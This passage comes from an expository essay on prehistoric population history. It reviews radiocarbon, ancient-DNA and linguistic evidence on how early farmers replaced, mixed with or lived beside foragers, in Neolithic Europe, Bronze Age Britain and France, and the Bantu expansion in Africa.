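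Shennan's team compared the dates with seven climate records and found no convincing relationship. They suggested that farmers had exhausted the soil, grown too numerous for the land or depended on too few species, and also considered disease. In Science News' *Ancient farming populations went boom, then bust*, a co-author also suggested that farming had used up natural resources. All of these explanations were speculative. The team looked for the regular cycles that overpopulation might produce and found none.

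Downey and colleagues, including Shennan, later combined data from 24 regions, counting years from the local arrival of farming. On average, population grew by 0.172 percent a year for 420 years, enough to double it. It then shrank by 0.024 percent a year for about 840 years, losing roughly a fifth. At that average rate, a village of 100 people would lose one person about every 40 years, though Downey and colleagues call the declines "catastrophic". Combining regions probably hides sharper falls, since the declines did not all come at the same time.

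Other researchers disagree about whether and when the busts happened, and about what caused them. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* finds no steep fall after the early growth in central Europe and southern Scandinavia, and a much later decline in south-east Europe than Bocquet-Appel had estimated. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* finds booms and busts but links them to the climate, contrary to Shennan's result. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* uses simulations to compare climate and conflict between groups as explanations, and favours conflict.

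Summing the dates is itself part of the problem. *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation* (2025) proposes treating the samples as random events and estimating when their rate changed, which should make it easier to tell a real boom from an artefact. But even a perfect estimate of the rate would still only measure activity.

Pollen provides a check that does not depend on which samples archaeologists choose to date. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*, a 2026 study of a genetic break at Bury in France, reports that forest grew back in the region between 2900 and 2500 BC. Forests also recovered in southern Sweden and eastern Denmark at around the same time, as they would if people had abandoned fields and pastures. This is good evidence of a real decline, but the decline came about 2,000 years after farming reached the Paris Basin, so it doesn't confirm the bust after the first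 boom.

### The end of the Linearbandkeramik

The first farming culture in central Europe was the Linearbandkeramik (LBK), named after the linear bands on its pottery. It lasted from about 5500 to 5000 BC. Spinney writes in *When the First Farmers Arrived in Europe, Inequality Evolved* that its farmers moved in jumps of up to hundreds of kilometres and later settled the land in between. They reached the Rhine by about 5300 BC, and the culture disappeared within a few centuries.

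Its end was violent in several places. At Talheim in Germany and Schletz in Austria, archaeologists have found the remains of massacres. *Early Neolithic executions indicated by clustered cranial trauma in the mass grave* interprets the head wounds of people buried at Halberstadt, also in Germany, as signs of execution. In *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe*, Fibiger, Ahlström and colleagues (2023) argue that attackers in such massacres killed men, women and children simply for belonging to the other group.

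Many villages were also abandoned. *The Cultural Project* finds a gap between the last LBK settlements and the next farming culture in Lower Alsace, and probably in other areas along the Rhine. But it notes that models of a general crisis were developed from a few dramatic sites, some of which may reflect unusual burial rites, and that the models often leave out what happened afterwards.

The known victims seem to have been mostly farmers. *Social and genetic diversity in first farmers of central Europe* examined DNA from Schletz, an LBK settlement, and found almost no relatives among the dead, so the victims must have come from a large population rather than one small community. Their DNA cannot identify the killers, but other farmers are the most likely killers, since they lived nearby in large numbers and the killings came centuries after farmers first settled the region.

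Farmers may also have killed foragers without leaving such clear evidence. Foragers were fewer and left far fewer burials, so archaeologists would be less likely to find a camp whose inhabitants had been killed. Fibiger and colleagues report head injuries in about 11 percent of 2,363 Neolithic individuals, compared with a rough estimate of 2.3 percent for earlier foragers, but the forager remains are too fragmentary for a reliable comparison. The massacres are evidence that farmers fought each other, but give little indication of how often they fought foragers.

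### Uneven growth and displacement

Steady growth does not explain the displacement of Europe's foragers well. If the averages from Downey and colleagues are right, a farming population grew to only about 1.7 times its starting size over 1,260 years, equivalent to steady growth of 0.04 percent a year. The growth rates of around 3 percent in the wave-of-advance models could have lasted only a few generations in any one place, while land there was still plentiful.

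The farmers' higher density was a more lasting advantage. If farmers were five times as dense as foragers, as Tsoupas and colleagues' genetic estimate suggests, a region could lose 60 percent of its farmers and still have twice as many farmers as it would have had foragers. So even a short boom followed by a bust could leave foragers in the minority.

Farming could also decline. Around 3200 BC, close to when forest was growing back in southern Sweden, some people on the coasts of Scandinavia partly returned to hunting and fishing. Archaeologists call them the Pitted Ware culture, which lasted about 900 years. According to Fibiger and colleagues, these people were genetically similar to the earlier foragers of western Europe. The farmers' advantage evidently depended on how well farming was doing locally.

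Radiocarbon dates from forager sites, analysed by Downey and colleagues, suggest that forager populations were growing slowly before farming arrived and declined steeply afterwards. In *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, a model of both foragers and farmers reproduces most of the rises and falls in the number of dates from Denmark, Iberia and Japan. But a forager family that took up farming would disappear from the forager dates and appear in the farming dates, just as if farmers had replaced it.

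## Ancient DNA from Europe: replacement, mixing and survival

Ancient DNA can distinguish two histories that look the same in radiocarbon dates. Later farmers should have the newcomers' ancestry if farmers moved in and the local foragers died out, but should still have forager ancestry if the foragers took up farming themselves. Geneticists can tell the two ancestries apart in Europe because the local foragers differed considerably in their DNA from the incoming farmers.

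### Estimating ancestry from a skeleton

Suppose a genetic variant has a frequency of 80 percent among early farmers and 20 percent among foragers. If its frequency in a later village is 65 percent, the villagers' ancestry could be three parts farmer to one part forager, because 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65. A single variant is weak evidence, since frequencies drift by chance and one skeleton has only two copies of that part of the genome. Geneticists therefore look for the proportions that best fit hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome.

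A widely used program called qpAdm makes this comparison indirectly. Researchers choose populations that might have contributed ancestry and more distant ones for reference. The program looks for a mixture of the possible sources that has the same relationship to the reference populations as the skeleton does. It also gives a margin of error and tests whether any mixture of the chosen sources fits. LaPolice and colleagues used 18 foragers and 21 early farmers as their main sources. They left out skeletons with a poor fit, a wide margin of error or a negative ancestry share.

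Farmers can end up with a high share of forager ancestry even if farmers and foragers rarely had children together anywhere, because that ancestry accumulates as the farmers advance. If farmers got 5 percent of their ancestry from local foragers at each stage of their advance, about half of their ancestry would be forager after 14 stages. Tsoupas and colleagues cite earlier simulations with a similar result.

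Ancestry doesn't reveal violence or motive either. Forager ancestry enters a farming population when a forager family starts to farm, a forager marries into a village, or a captive has a farmer's child. Tsoupas and colleagues' simulations treat all three as the same event, and LaPolice and colleagues note that what they call "learning" could have been voluntary or forced. When forager ancestry is missing, genomes don't show whether the foragers starved, moved away or died in a raid, though skeletons can preserve signs of violence, such as an axe wound in a skull.

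### Few converts and few mixed couples

LaPolice and colleagues asked how many foragers could have joined the farmers without leaving more forager ancestry than the skeletons contain. They began with reaction-diffusion equations similar to those of the 1996 model, which track original farmers, converts and foragers separately. In the model, farmers start at one end of a 3,000-kilometre strip of land and spread along it for 100 generations. If every ten farmers at the edge of the advance convert one forager per generation, farmer ancestry ends up below 50 percent on average. In Neolithic Europe it was above 75 percent, so conversion must have been rarer than that.

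They then simulated individual people on a map of Europe. Each year, every person moves a few kilometres in a random direction, may have a child with someone who lives within 10 kilometres, and may die, with a probability that depends on age and local crowding. Everyone has a pair of chromosomes with markers that record which parts came from the original farmers. Foragers can become farmers, and are more likely to if many people around them farm. The child of a farmer and a forager grows up as a farmer, but letting such children follow either parent made little difference.

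The team ran the simulation with different conversion rates and compared the results with the ancestry of 618 Neolithic people. Farmer ancestry in these people declined by about 7.5 percentage points for every 1,000 kilometres from a starting point near Ankara. A conversion rate of about 0.001 a year matched this decline most closely. At that rate, only one farmer in 1,000 converted a forager each year at the edge of the advance, while in areas where nearly everyone already farmed, each remaining forager had a 0.1 percent chance of converting each year.

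If all the forager ancestry came from mixed couples instead, fewer than 3 percent of matings were between the two groups. Each calculation assumes the other route contributed nothing, so the true rates were probably lower still. Over a 25-year generation, the conversion rate is 0.025 foragers per farmer, about a hundredth of Fort's estimate from missionaries' records.

The result holds up well when the assumptions change. The estimates stayed between about 0.0007 and 0.0013 when the team added mountains and fast travel along rivers and coasts, used a different table of death rates, and analysed early and late skeletons separately. This range is a better guide to the uncertainty than the margin of error of only about 1 percent for any single version, since changing the death rates alone lowered the estimate by 30 percent. Ancestry also varied a lot locally, and distance from Ankara explains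 only a little over a third of the variation.

Such a low rate of conversion could not have ended foraging by itself, because a forager population able to grow by 1 percent a year could replace ten times as many people as it lost to conversion. In the simulation, the foragers disappear because of crowding. Each farmer takes up as much of a forager's living space as another forager would, and farmers live twenty times as densely, so deaths among nearby foragers soon exceed births. LaPolice and colleagues based these assumptions on earlier models, so their results are evidence that few foragers joined the farmers, but not that crowding eliminated the rest.

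The simulated farmers and foragers also have the same birth rate, but the farmers still take over the continent. Farmers therefore did not need a higher intrinsic growth rate to produce the ancestry found in Neolithic skeletons, as long as they could live much more densely than foragers.

### Migration without a change in ancestry

Researchers often take a large change in ancestry as a sign that people migrated, and the lack of one as a sign that local people learned from their neighbours. LaPolice and colleagues warn that the second inference can be wrong. Suppose farmers spread by founding one settlement after another, and a tenth of the founders at each new site are local foragers who have just taken up farming. The recruits' children also farm and have families as large as everyone else's, so they are equally likely to found the next settlement. After 20 settlements, only 12 percent of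 the farmers' ancestry comes from the original farmers, even though nine-tenths of the founders came from the previous settlement each time.

Farming spread to these settlements mainly through migration, as an archaeologist would conclude from their dates. But a geneticist who looked only at the last few settlements might conclude that the locals had learned to farm from someone else.

In the team's simulations, farmer ancestry failed to spread across the map at conversion rates between 0.005 and 0.1 a year, even though conversion accounted for less than half of the speed of the front. The team calls such an expansion "predominantly demic" because conversion contributed the smaller share of the speed. That label depends on the definition, and near the top of the range one could reasonably call the process mixed. For the real expansion into Europe, the team estimates that conversion contributed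 only 0.5 percent of the speed.

They suggest that farming may have spread this way within south-west Asia, where ancestry changed little. A region whose ancestry hardly changed may still have lost its old society, if most of its people descended from locals who took up farming. A survey that counted displacement only by ancestry turnover would miss such cases.

### Long coexistence along the Danube

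Tsoupas and colleagues studied a smaller area, using 67 high-quality genomes (16 from foragers and 51 from farmers) from 17 sites between north-western Anatolia and central Europe. They counted the genetic differences between each pair of people rather than estimating ancestry shares first. They then simulated both populations on a grid of squares 100 kilometres wide, choosing random values for the unknown quantities, and kept the runs whose simulated DNA was most like the real DNA. About 96 percent of the runs failed before this comparison, usually because the simulated foragers died out too early or survived too long.

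The team compared six scenarios for how readily farmers and foragers mixed:

- at a constant rate everywhere
- more with distance from Anatolia
- more with time since the farmers arrived
- more with both distance and time
- less with distance from Anatolia
- more with time, but only for a limited period, after which the rate stays level

The last scenario had a 77 percent probability of being the best of the six, though it is also the most flexible, which may have helped it. When the team left it out, the scenario in which mixing simply increased with time came first, with 43 percent, but in tests on simulated data the method correctly identified this scenario only about a quarter of the time. An increase over time is therefore likely but not certain. The team could not tell whether mixing also varied with distance, partly because the oldest farmer genomes come from places near Anatolia.

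Several of the estimates depend heavily on the ranges that the team allowed. The simulations allowed mixing rates from 0 to 10 percent, and the final estimates run from 0.2 to 9.6 percent, so the DNA barely narrowed the range. The increase in mixing lasted an estimated 70 generations or so, but anything from 2 to 136 is plausible. The estimated effective population sizes in each square, 1,769 for farmers and 357 for foragers, are close to the midpoints of the ranges that the team had chosen, which were 1,800 and 360. The genomes are therefore compatible with a fivefold gap in effective population size but add little evidence for it.

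The evidence for weak competition comes mainly from the late dates of some forager skeletons, not from the DNA. After trial runs, the team limited competition to 15 to 37 percent so that the simulated foragers would survive long enough, and then estimated it at about 15 to 33 percent. They think farmers may have settled in places that foragers didn't use, or crops may have grown less well in the north. Either would also explain why the two groups seldom mixed at first.

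Tsoupas and colleagues agree with LaPolice and colleagues that mixing was rare, and both studies suggest that it became more common over time. LaPolice and colleagues estimate a conversion rate of 0.0007 a year for skeletons more than 6,500 years old and 0.0013 for those less than 5,500 years old. The two teams model mixing differently, so their rates are not directly comparable.

They differ more on what happened to the foragers. In LaPolice's simulation farmers quickly crowd them out, while in Tsoupas's the two peoples live side by side in central Europe for many generations. The longer overlap fits the archaeology better. It may also mean that LaPolice's conversion rate is too high, because foragers who survived longer had more years in which to convert. LaPolice's farmers also spread through many short moves, whereas Tsoupas's simulation relies on occasional journeys of around 800 kilometres.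 Without these, only 0.03 percent of its runs put people in the right places at the right times.

Both studies assumed how fast farmers and foragers could multiply rather than estimating it. Tsoupas and colleagues set growth at 55 percent a generation for farmers and 20 percent for foragers when land was plentiful, while LaPolice and colleagues gave both groups the same rate. Each model can reproduce its genetic data, so those data are poor evidence that faster growth gave farmers the advantage.

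### Survival in the wetlands

Around 5500 BC, farmers of the LBK culture settled on fertile soils in the south of the Netherlands. People to their north, in a landscape of rivers, peat bogs, dunes and coast, continued to live mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering, and gradually added some farming. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 112 people who lived in this region and nearby parts of Belgium and Germany between 8500 and 1700 BC.

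In most of central and western Europe, forager ancestry fell below 30 percent when farming arrived, but in the Rhine-Meuse region it stayed at roughly 40 to 50 percent until about 2500 BC. Forager ancestry varied widely among the earliest people there who did some farming, between 4400 and 3800 BC. A mother and daughter at Nieuwegein had only forager ancestors, while four other people in the region had 37 to 45 percent forager ancestry. These differences suggest that the mixing was recent, because after many generations of intermarriage everyone in a community has similar proportions.

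Most of the farmer ancestry came from women. Men inherit their Y chromosome from their fathers, and all 43 Neolithic men with usable Y-chromosome data had types already common among European foragers. Mitochondrial DNA comes from the mother, and 50 of 71 people had types that probably came from farmers. Farmer ancestry was also higher on the X chromosome than in the rest of the genome, which fits this pattern because women have two X chromosomes and men have one, so women contribute more of the X chromosomes in the next generation.

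Olalde and colleagues think that forager communities took in women from farming communities, who may have brought knowledge of farming with them. The DNA can't show whether these women came by choice, through arranged marriages or as captives. Researchers usually picture foragers joining farmers instead, and most simulations of the wider expansion assume this. In Tsoupas's model, genes can pass only from foragers to farmers, so it could not reproduce a forager community that absorbed farmer women.

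These communities may have survived because of the land, which probably narrowed the gap in density between foragers and farmers and limited competition. The wetlands would have supported many foragers with fish, game and wild plants, while much of the ground was poor for LBK farming. The LBK settlers also preferred different soils, so they would have taken little that the foragers used. Forager ancestry also lasted well in Scandinavia and on the Baltic coast, where farming was harder too.

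This explanation is a reasonable inference, but nobody has tested it against the alternatives. High forager ancestry also extended inland along the Rhine and the Meuse, so wet ground was probably not the only cause. Olalde's team thinks people along the rivers kept in contact with each other, often more than with closer neighbours away from the water. The region did have contact with farmers. Three people from Tiel, who lived around 3700 BC, had only about 20 percent forager ancestry, and they or their recent ancestors had probably come from farming communities to the south-east.

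By the end, about half of the wetland communities' ancestry came from farmers, and the communities raised some animals and grew some crops. Unlike most European foragers, they made these changes while keeping their land.

Some foragers changed their diet without any change in ancestry. Ancient Herald's *6,000-year-old Danish hunter-gatherer lived through the arrival of the first farmers* (2026) describes a man of entirely forager ancestry who died around 3800 BC on Sejerø, a small island 18 kilometres from Zealand. Farming had reached Zealand about a century earlier. The chemistry of his teeth shows that he ate mostly seafood as a child, and that from his teens more of his protein came from the land.

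Anders Fischer, John Meadows and their colleagues think this food probably came from farmers. Inland foragers usually ate freshwater fish, but the man didn't, and his grave resembled those of early farmers. But the chemistry can't distinguish a farmer's cow from a wild animal. Even if the team is right, this is only one man, and nobody knows whether he had children who survived.

Fischer, Sjögren and colleagues (2024), in *Vittrup Man*, describe another man found in Denmark, who was closely related to foragers from Norway and Sweden and grew up on fish and sea mammals. Near the end of his teens he moved to a farming society and began to eat as its members did, including sheep or goat. He may have been a trader or a captive, according to Scimex's *3100 year old 'Vittrup Man' switched from forager to farmer*. His genome would be the same in either case, and his diet much the same.

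### Farmers displaced in Britain

The farmers who had replaced most of Europe's foragers were later partly replaced themselves. From about 3000 BC, people with ancestry from herders on the steppe north of the Black Sea spread into central and northern Europe. Archaeologists associate them first with the Corded Ware culture and later, in some regions, with Bell Beaker pottery. In the Rhine-Meuse wetlands, people adopted Corded Ware pottery, but their ancestry changed little at first. Of three people sampled from these communities, one had no steppe ancestry, and the other two got only 12 to 16 percent of their ancestry from Corded Ware people.

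Bell Beaker communities appeared there after 2500 BC, and only 13 to 18 percent of their ancestry was local. They lived along the same rivers and dunes as the earlier inhabitants and combined farming with some hunting. The wetlands may have protected those inhabitants from farmers who wanted different soil, but would have offered less protection from people who could use the same places.

At about the same time, Britain's population changed even more. Armit and Reich (2021), in *The return of the Beaker Folk?*, estimate that newcomers replaced 93 percent of the gene pool. None of the 51 Neolithic people in the study they discuss had steppe ancestry, while all 37 people from Beaker graves and all 67 from later periods had a lot of it. Both men and women came from the continent. Olalde and colleagues trace most of these migrants to the Rhine-Meuse region or a genetically similar population.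 They estimate that by the Early Bronze Age at most 8 percent of ancestry in Britain, and possibly none, came from its earlier farmers.

One objection is that archaeologists find Beaker burials easily, so they may have sampled too many immigrants. Armit and Reich reply that if the immigrants had been a small minority, the older ancestry would have returned as the immigrants married into the larger local population. It recovered only slightly over the following centuries. This is a strong argument that the newcomers eventually outnumbered the locals, but it doesn't show how quickly this happened.

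Armit and Reich consider two possible timelines. Under their "Beaker Colonisation" hypothesis, migrants brought the new ancestry and the new culture together between about 2450 and 2100 BC, and perhaps faster. Under "Steppe Drift", people with steppe ancestry arrived gradually from as early as 2700 BC until about 2000 BC, and the pottery spread for mostly separate reasons. Evidence to decide between them is scarce because, in the centuries before the Beaker burials, people in Britain usually cremated their dead or disposed of them in ways that left few remains. Local people may have survived for generations without leaving skeletons for geneticists to sample.

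*Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers* (Vuković, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2026) adds 30 genomes from south-west England. Everyone sampled from before about 3100 BC had the ancestry of earlier farmers, and everyone sampled from after about 2550 BC had steppe ancestry. There are no genomes from the centuries in between. One woman with steppe ancestry, from a long barrow at Sale's Lot in Gloucestershire, dates to between 2622 and 2467 BC, slightly before the usual date for the arrival of Beaker culture. This slightly favours an earlier start to the migration, but one person is not enough to establish that it was gradual.

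She was buried in a barrow that was already about a thousand years old. Newcomers reused at least two other old monuments in the area, and without the DNA evidence, archaeologists might have taken this reuse as a sign that the same people still lived there. Vuković and colleagues also estimated how much of the newcomers' ancestry came from local farmers, but for several people the margin of error includes zero, so they may have had none.

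There is little sign of a violent conquest. Armit and Reich know of no mass graves, battle sites or increase in injuries from this period, although violence often leaves few traces. They think Britain may have had too few people for much conflict over land. Dates from burnt cereal grains suggest that farming declined sharply around 3350 BC and again around 2850 BC, and recovered only from about 2450 BC. Woodland had grown back in places, and some soils were exhausted. New diseases, possibly brought by the migrants, may also have reduced the population. Animal bones from monuments near Stonehenge suggest that people travelled long distances to gather there, which may explain how Stonehenge could have been built despite a small population.

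### A break between two farming populations at Bury

At Bury, 50 kilometres north of Paris, people without steppe ancestry replaced other farmers. Two groups buried their dead in the same long stone-lined tomb, the first around 3200 to 3100 BC and the second over several centuries until about 2470 BC. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* reports usable genomes from 132 of the 316 people in the tomb. Both groups descended mainly from Europe's early farmers. The first was genetically closest to other people from the Paris Basin and western Germany, while the second got on average more than 80 percent of its ancestry from a population like that of Neolithic Iberia.

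The team tested whether the second group could have descended from the first by measuring how much DNA they shared in long, unbroken stretches, which indicate recent common ancestors. Each group shared more of this DNA with at least ten other Neolithic groups than with the other group at Bury. Simulations in which the later group descended entirely from the earlier one could not reproduce this pattern, though some people from the earlier group may have had descendants in the later one.

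The first group's skeletons include an unusually high number of young people, which could mean war, famine or disease. As with other cemeteries, it could also mean that the population had been growing quickly, but this is less likely because the genomes suggest that the group's effective population had recently shrunk. The team found plague bacteria in both groups, more often in the first, but Martin Sikora says in Technology Networks' *Ancient DNA Reveals Dramatic Population Replacement in France 5,000 Years Ago* that there is no strong case that plague alone caused the collapse.

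One man in the first group had three wounds in his skull, apparently from an axe. He belonged to the oldest generation of a family that kept using the tomb for several more generations, so the wounds are clear evidence of violence but not of conquest by the second group. Burials then stopped and forest grew back. Laure Salanova, who led the Bury project, thinks the decline left room for people to move in from the south.

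### Density and growth among the newcomers

Europe's first farmers almost certainly lived at higher densities than the foragers they replaced, though how much higher is uncertain. It is much less clear that the newcomers in Britain and the Paris Basin had this advantage. They replaced other farmers, whose numbers seem to have been well below what the land had once supported. The second group at Bury had a larger effective population than the first. But its burials were spread over centuries, which may mean that the population was greatly reduced or that the tomb was reserved for selected people, according to Philippe Chambon, who analysed the skeletons.

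The newcomers' share of Britain's population rose quickly. Suppose that they made up a tenth of the population at first and nine-tenths at the end, without mixing or further immigration. If this took 350 years, as under the colonisation hypothesis, their annual growth rate must have been about 1.3 percentage points higher than the locals'. If it took 700 years, as under the drift hypothesis, the difference was about 0.6 points. Continued immigration would reduce the difference needed in both cases.

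Such a difference could come from large immigrant families or just as easily from high death rates among the locals. If the locals were declining by half a percent a year, the newcomers would have needed to grow by only 0.1 percent a year on the slower timeline. Saying that they displaced the locals by growing faster would then be misleading, because their own growth would have been almost too slow to notice. The DNA shows whose descendants became more common, but it would look the same whether the newcomers wanted many children or simply avoided a disaster.

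Some people in the first group at Bury already had a lot of Iberian ancestry. Growth would have mattered more if their descendants had multiplied until they dominated the region. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* considers this possibility but finds it less likely than a new migration. If only a few families had founded the later population, its genomes should be much less diverse than they are, and the two groups should have more recent ancestors in common.

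## Languages and genomes of the Bantu expansion

Geneticists have far fewer ancient genomes from Africa than from Europe, partly because bones and DNA preserve less well there. Wang, Goldstein and colleagues counted 85 published ancient genomes from the whole continent, compared with about 3,500 from Eurasia (*Ancient genomes reveal complex patterns of population movement, interaction, and replacement*, 2020). Researchers on the Bantu expansion therefore rely heavily on comparing the languages and DNA of living people. This evidence reveals little about a people who left no speakers of their language and few descendants.

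### How linguists build and date a family tree

Linguists start with a list of about 100 everyday meanings, such as "water" and parts of the body, because people seldom borrow words for these from their neighbours. They then decide which words in different languages are cognates, meaning they descend from the same older word. They look for regular differences in sound, because resemblance alone isn't enough. For instance, English has a t in "water", "foot" and "eat" where German has an s sound in "Wasser", "Fuß" and "essen".

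Languages that share more cognates probably separated more recently. Suppose two languages have cognates for 90 of the 100 meanings, and each has cognates with a third language for only 70. The third language probably split off first. If languages replace words at a steady rate, the fraction of meanings for which two languages still have cognates t years after they split is e^(−2kt), where k is the yearly rate at which each language replaces its words. The exponent includes a 2 because both languages are changing. If archaeologists date the split between the first two languages to 1,000 years ago, k is about 0.00005, and the third language split off about 3,400 years ago.

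Languages don't change at a steady rate, so researchers now use programs that let the rate vary. These programs try a very large number of trees and favour those that make the observed pattern of cognates most probable. This produces a sample of trees, and a branch that appears in nearly all of them is fairly secure. To put calendar dates on the branches, researchers have to supply a few dates from archaeology.

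In *Bantu Expansion Shows Habitat Alters the Route and Pace of Human Dispersals*, Grollemund, Branford and colleagues (2015) built a tree of this kind for 424 languages and dated it with four archaeological events. Two came from Shum Laka, a rock shelter in Cameroon where polished stone tools and a new type of pottery gradually replaced older tools. The third was the founding of the first villages in southern Cameroon, between about 1500 and 1000 BC. The fourth was the appearance of Urewe pottery near Africa's Great Lakes, which the team dated to 500 BC.

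These dates help only if the people at each site spoke the language assumed for them, which can't be determined from their pottery. Urewe is the most doubtful of the four, because some of its pottery seems to be several centuries older than 500 BC and its first makers may not have spoken a Bantu language.

### The route through the rainforest

On this tree, Bantu speakers began to spread about 4,800 years ago, and one group after another branched off as the main line moved south. The eastern languages came from this line after it had passed the rainforest. According to an older theory, speakers of the eastern languages separated near the start and went around the north of the forest.

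Grollemund's team then placed the languages on a map and compared the reconstructed route with random movement. The migrants had kept to savannah more than they would have by chance. They probably passed through the Sangha River Interval, a corridor of savannah about 400 kilometres wide that opened in the forest as the climate changed. Moves from savannah into rainforest took about 300 years longer on average than similar moves within one habitat. There are no such delays in the simple wave-of-advance model, in which all land is alike. Farmers used to savannah seem to have lost some of their advantage at the edge of the forest.

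Researchers disagree about when the crossing took place. *Phylogeographic analysis of the Bantu language expansion supports a rainforest route* analyzed 419 languages, drawing partly on the same word lists, and dated the crossing to about 4,400 years ago, nearly 2,000 years before the corridor had fully opened. It argues that early farmers could have followed the more open forest along rivers and burned clearings for their fields. The study assumes that when a population splits, one part stays and the other leaves. It also omits a date from early eastern sites because the languages spoken there may have later died out. The two studies share much of their vocabulary data, so their results probably differ mainly because of choices like these.

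Reconstructing a migration route from a language tree is risky. *Can Bayesian phylogeography reconstruct migrations and expansions in linguistic evolution?* tested a common version of the method on simulated languages and found that it works well when speakers spread out gradually but fails badly when they migrate in a particular direction. The Bantu homeland is at one corner of today's Bantu-speaking area, so some of the movement may have been directional, which makes the trees better evidence of how the languages are related than of the routes their speakers took.

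Independent evidence on the route is mixed. Fortes-Lima and colleagues ran a million genetic simulations for each of three possibilities. A route through the forest fitted the DNA about as well as a combination of routes through and around it, while the northern route alone fitted much worse. But *Modelling the Spread of Farming in the Bantu-Speaking Regions of Africa* (Russell, Silva and Steele, 2014) used radiocarbon dates and found some support for an early split. It took pottery as a sign of the first farmers, so its result has the same weakness as the dates on the language tree.

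### Migration and genetic diversity

People could have learned Bantu languages from their neighbours without anyone moving far. To find out whether the speakers themselves had moved, Fortes-Lima and colleagues collected DNA from 1,763 living Africans, including 1,526 Bantu speakers from 147 populations in 14 countries.

If small groups repeatedly left to found new settlements, genetic diversity should fall with distance from the homeland, because each group carries only some of the variants in the community it left. On a common measure of diversity, a group of N founders is expected to lose a fraction 1/(2N) of that community's diversity. With 25 founders the loss is only 2 percent, but ten such foundings in a row leave 82 percent of the original diversity.

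Genetic diversity among Bantu speakers fell steadily with distance from Cameroon. The pattern was clearer when DNA from other African populations was excluded, leaving only West African ancestry. This is good evidence of migration, since local people who had only changed their language would have had little West African ancestry.

Tallman, Sungo and colleagues (2023), in *Whole genomes from Angola and Mozambique inform about the origins and dispersals*, sequenced 350 genomes, most from Cabinda in northern Angola and the rest from Maputo in Mozambique. Ancestry related to Bantu speakers averaged 99 percent in the Cabinda sample and 97 percent in the Maputo sample. Diversity again fell towards the east and south, but the team found no such decline between Cameroon and Cabinda. On this first part of the journey, migrants may have travelled in larger groups or stayed in touch with the people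 they had left.

Tallman and colleagues describe this as almost complete replacement of local genetic diversity, but peaceful mixing could also produce these figures. In Diogenes's imaginary country, where farmers and foragers hold equal areas of land, mixing alone would leave 3 percent forager ancestry if farmers lived about 32 times as densely as foragers. We can't tell from the genomes what the real density gap was, or whether the foragers had already lost land and people before the mixing began.

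In other regions, Bantu speakers got a substantial share of their ancestry from local peoples. Fortes-Lima and colleagues found ancestry from rainforest foragers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic, and ancestry from Khoisan peoples in parts of southern Africa. In Kenya and Uganda, the additional ancestry was related to that of people who speak Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Somali.

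In each region this ancestry came from local peoples, with no sign that Bantu speakers had picked up any of it earlier along the route. In Europe, by contrast, forager ancestry could have built up in stages as the farmers advanced. Fortes-Lima and colleagues suggest that some Bantu speakers moved on before they had mixed much with local people. If so, most of the mixing happened between settled neighbours after the frontier had passed.

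The estimated dates of mixing become more recent with distance from Cameroon, and the team infers from this that Bantu speakers advanced at a roughly constant rate. The dates only weakly support this, since distance explains just 20 percent of their variation. Mixing could also have begun soon after arrival in one place and centuries after arrival in another.

### Foragers and herders before the farmers

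Wang and colleagues added 20 ancient genomes: ten from Kenya, five from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, four from Botswana and one from Uganda. The oldest belonged to a forager who lived at Kakapel in western Kenya about 3,900 years ago. About 18 percent (±6 points) of this person's ancestry was related to the Mbuti, who now live in the Congo rainforest. Another early forager population in Kenya may have had a little ancestry related to the San of southern Africa. Forager populations that now live far apart therefore seem to have once been in contact, before their ranges shrank.

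Farmers and herders may have caused part of this contraction by surrounding the foragers who remained. Wang and colleagues also mention a drying climate, which could have separated forager populations before anyone farmed nearby. There are too few genomes to tell how much each contributed.

In much of eastern and southern Africa, the foragers' first food-producing neighbours were herders who did not speak Bantu languages. Herders had reached southern Kenya by about 3,500 years ago, and foragers lived alongside them for a long time. Two people from Molo Cave, who died roughly 2,000 and 1,400 years ago, came from a herding society but had at least half forager ancestry. Foragers on the coast and around Lake Victoria show little sign of mixing with the herders. Wang and colleagues suggest that fishing may have supported larger forager populations there, as it may have in the Rhine-Meuse wetlands.

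Herders also seem to have reached Botswana before Bantu-speaking farmers. Two men from Xaro, in the Okavango Delta, who lived between about AD 700 and 1000, had Bantu-speaking, forager and herder ancestors. Among the people sampled from the delta, 14 to 22 percent of ancestry was related to East African herders.

Geneticists can work out the order of mixing from the length of DNA segments. Chromosomes exchange pieces in every generation, so ancestry from an older mixture survives in shorter stretches. In the people from Botswana, herder and forager ancestry mixed first, and Bantu-related ancestry came later. This fits linguistic and archaeological evidence that herding spread to southern Africa before Bantu speakers arrived. The DNA alone is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show where the herders and foragers first mixed.

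### What became of the earlier peoples

The BaTwa of Zambia have been partly absorbed by their Bantu-speaking neighbours. They speak the same languages as those neighbours, or dialects of them, but live mainly by fishing and hunting around the Kafue Flats and Lake Bangweulu. Breton and colleagues studied 80 BaTwa and estimated that about 31 percent of their ancestry at Kafue and 19 percent at Bangweulu is forager-like, compared with 11 to 13 percent in three farming populations.

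Another method, which uses a Khoisan population to represent the foragers, estimates forager ancestry at about 21 percent for the Kafue BaTwa, 10 percent for the Bangweulu BaTwa, and between almost nothing and 4 percent for the farmers. The estimates differ partly because no known population closely matches the foragers who once lived there. By either method, most of the BaTwa's ancestry is West African, but their neighbours still treat them as a separate and inferior people. Some BaTwa are reluctant to call themselves BaTwa in front of farmers.

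Farmers may have reached the Luangwa valley in eastern Zambia as early as AD 100, but foragers remained there until about 1700. Good soil and plentiful game may have let the two peoples live fairly independently. Tsetse flies, which spread disease among cattle, may also have kept people with livestock out of some areas. No foragers live in the valley today, but local farmers remember them in their oral histories.

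In the Central African rainforest, foragers have survived beside farmers as separate peoples. In *Transition 2*, Coupé, Hombert and colleagues describe more than twenty groups, with at most a few hundred thousand members altogether. Forager families often trade with the same farming families for generations. The foragers bring meat and other forest products to the village and return with crops, cooking pots and iron tools. No group now lives entirely on wild food.

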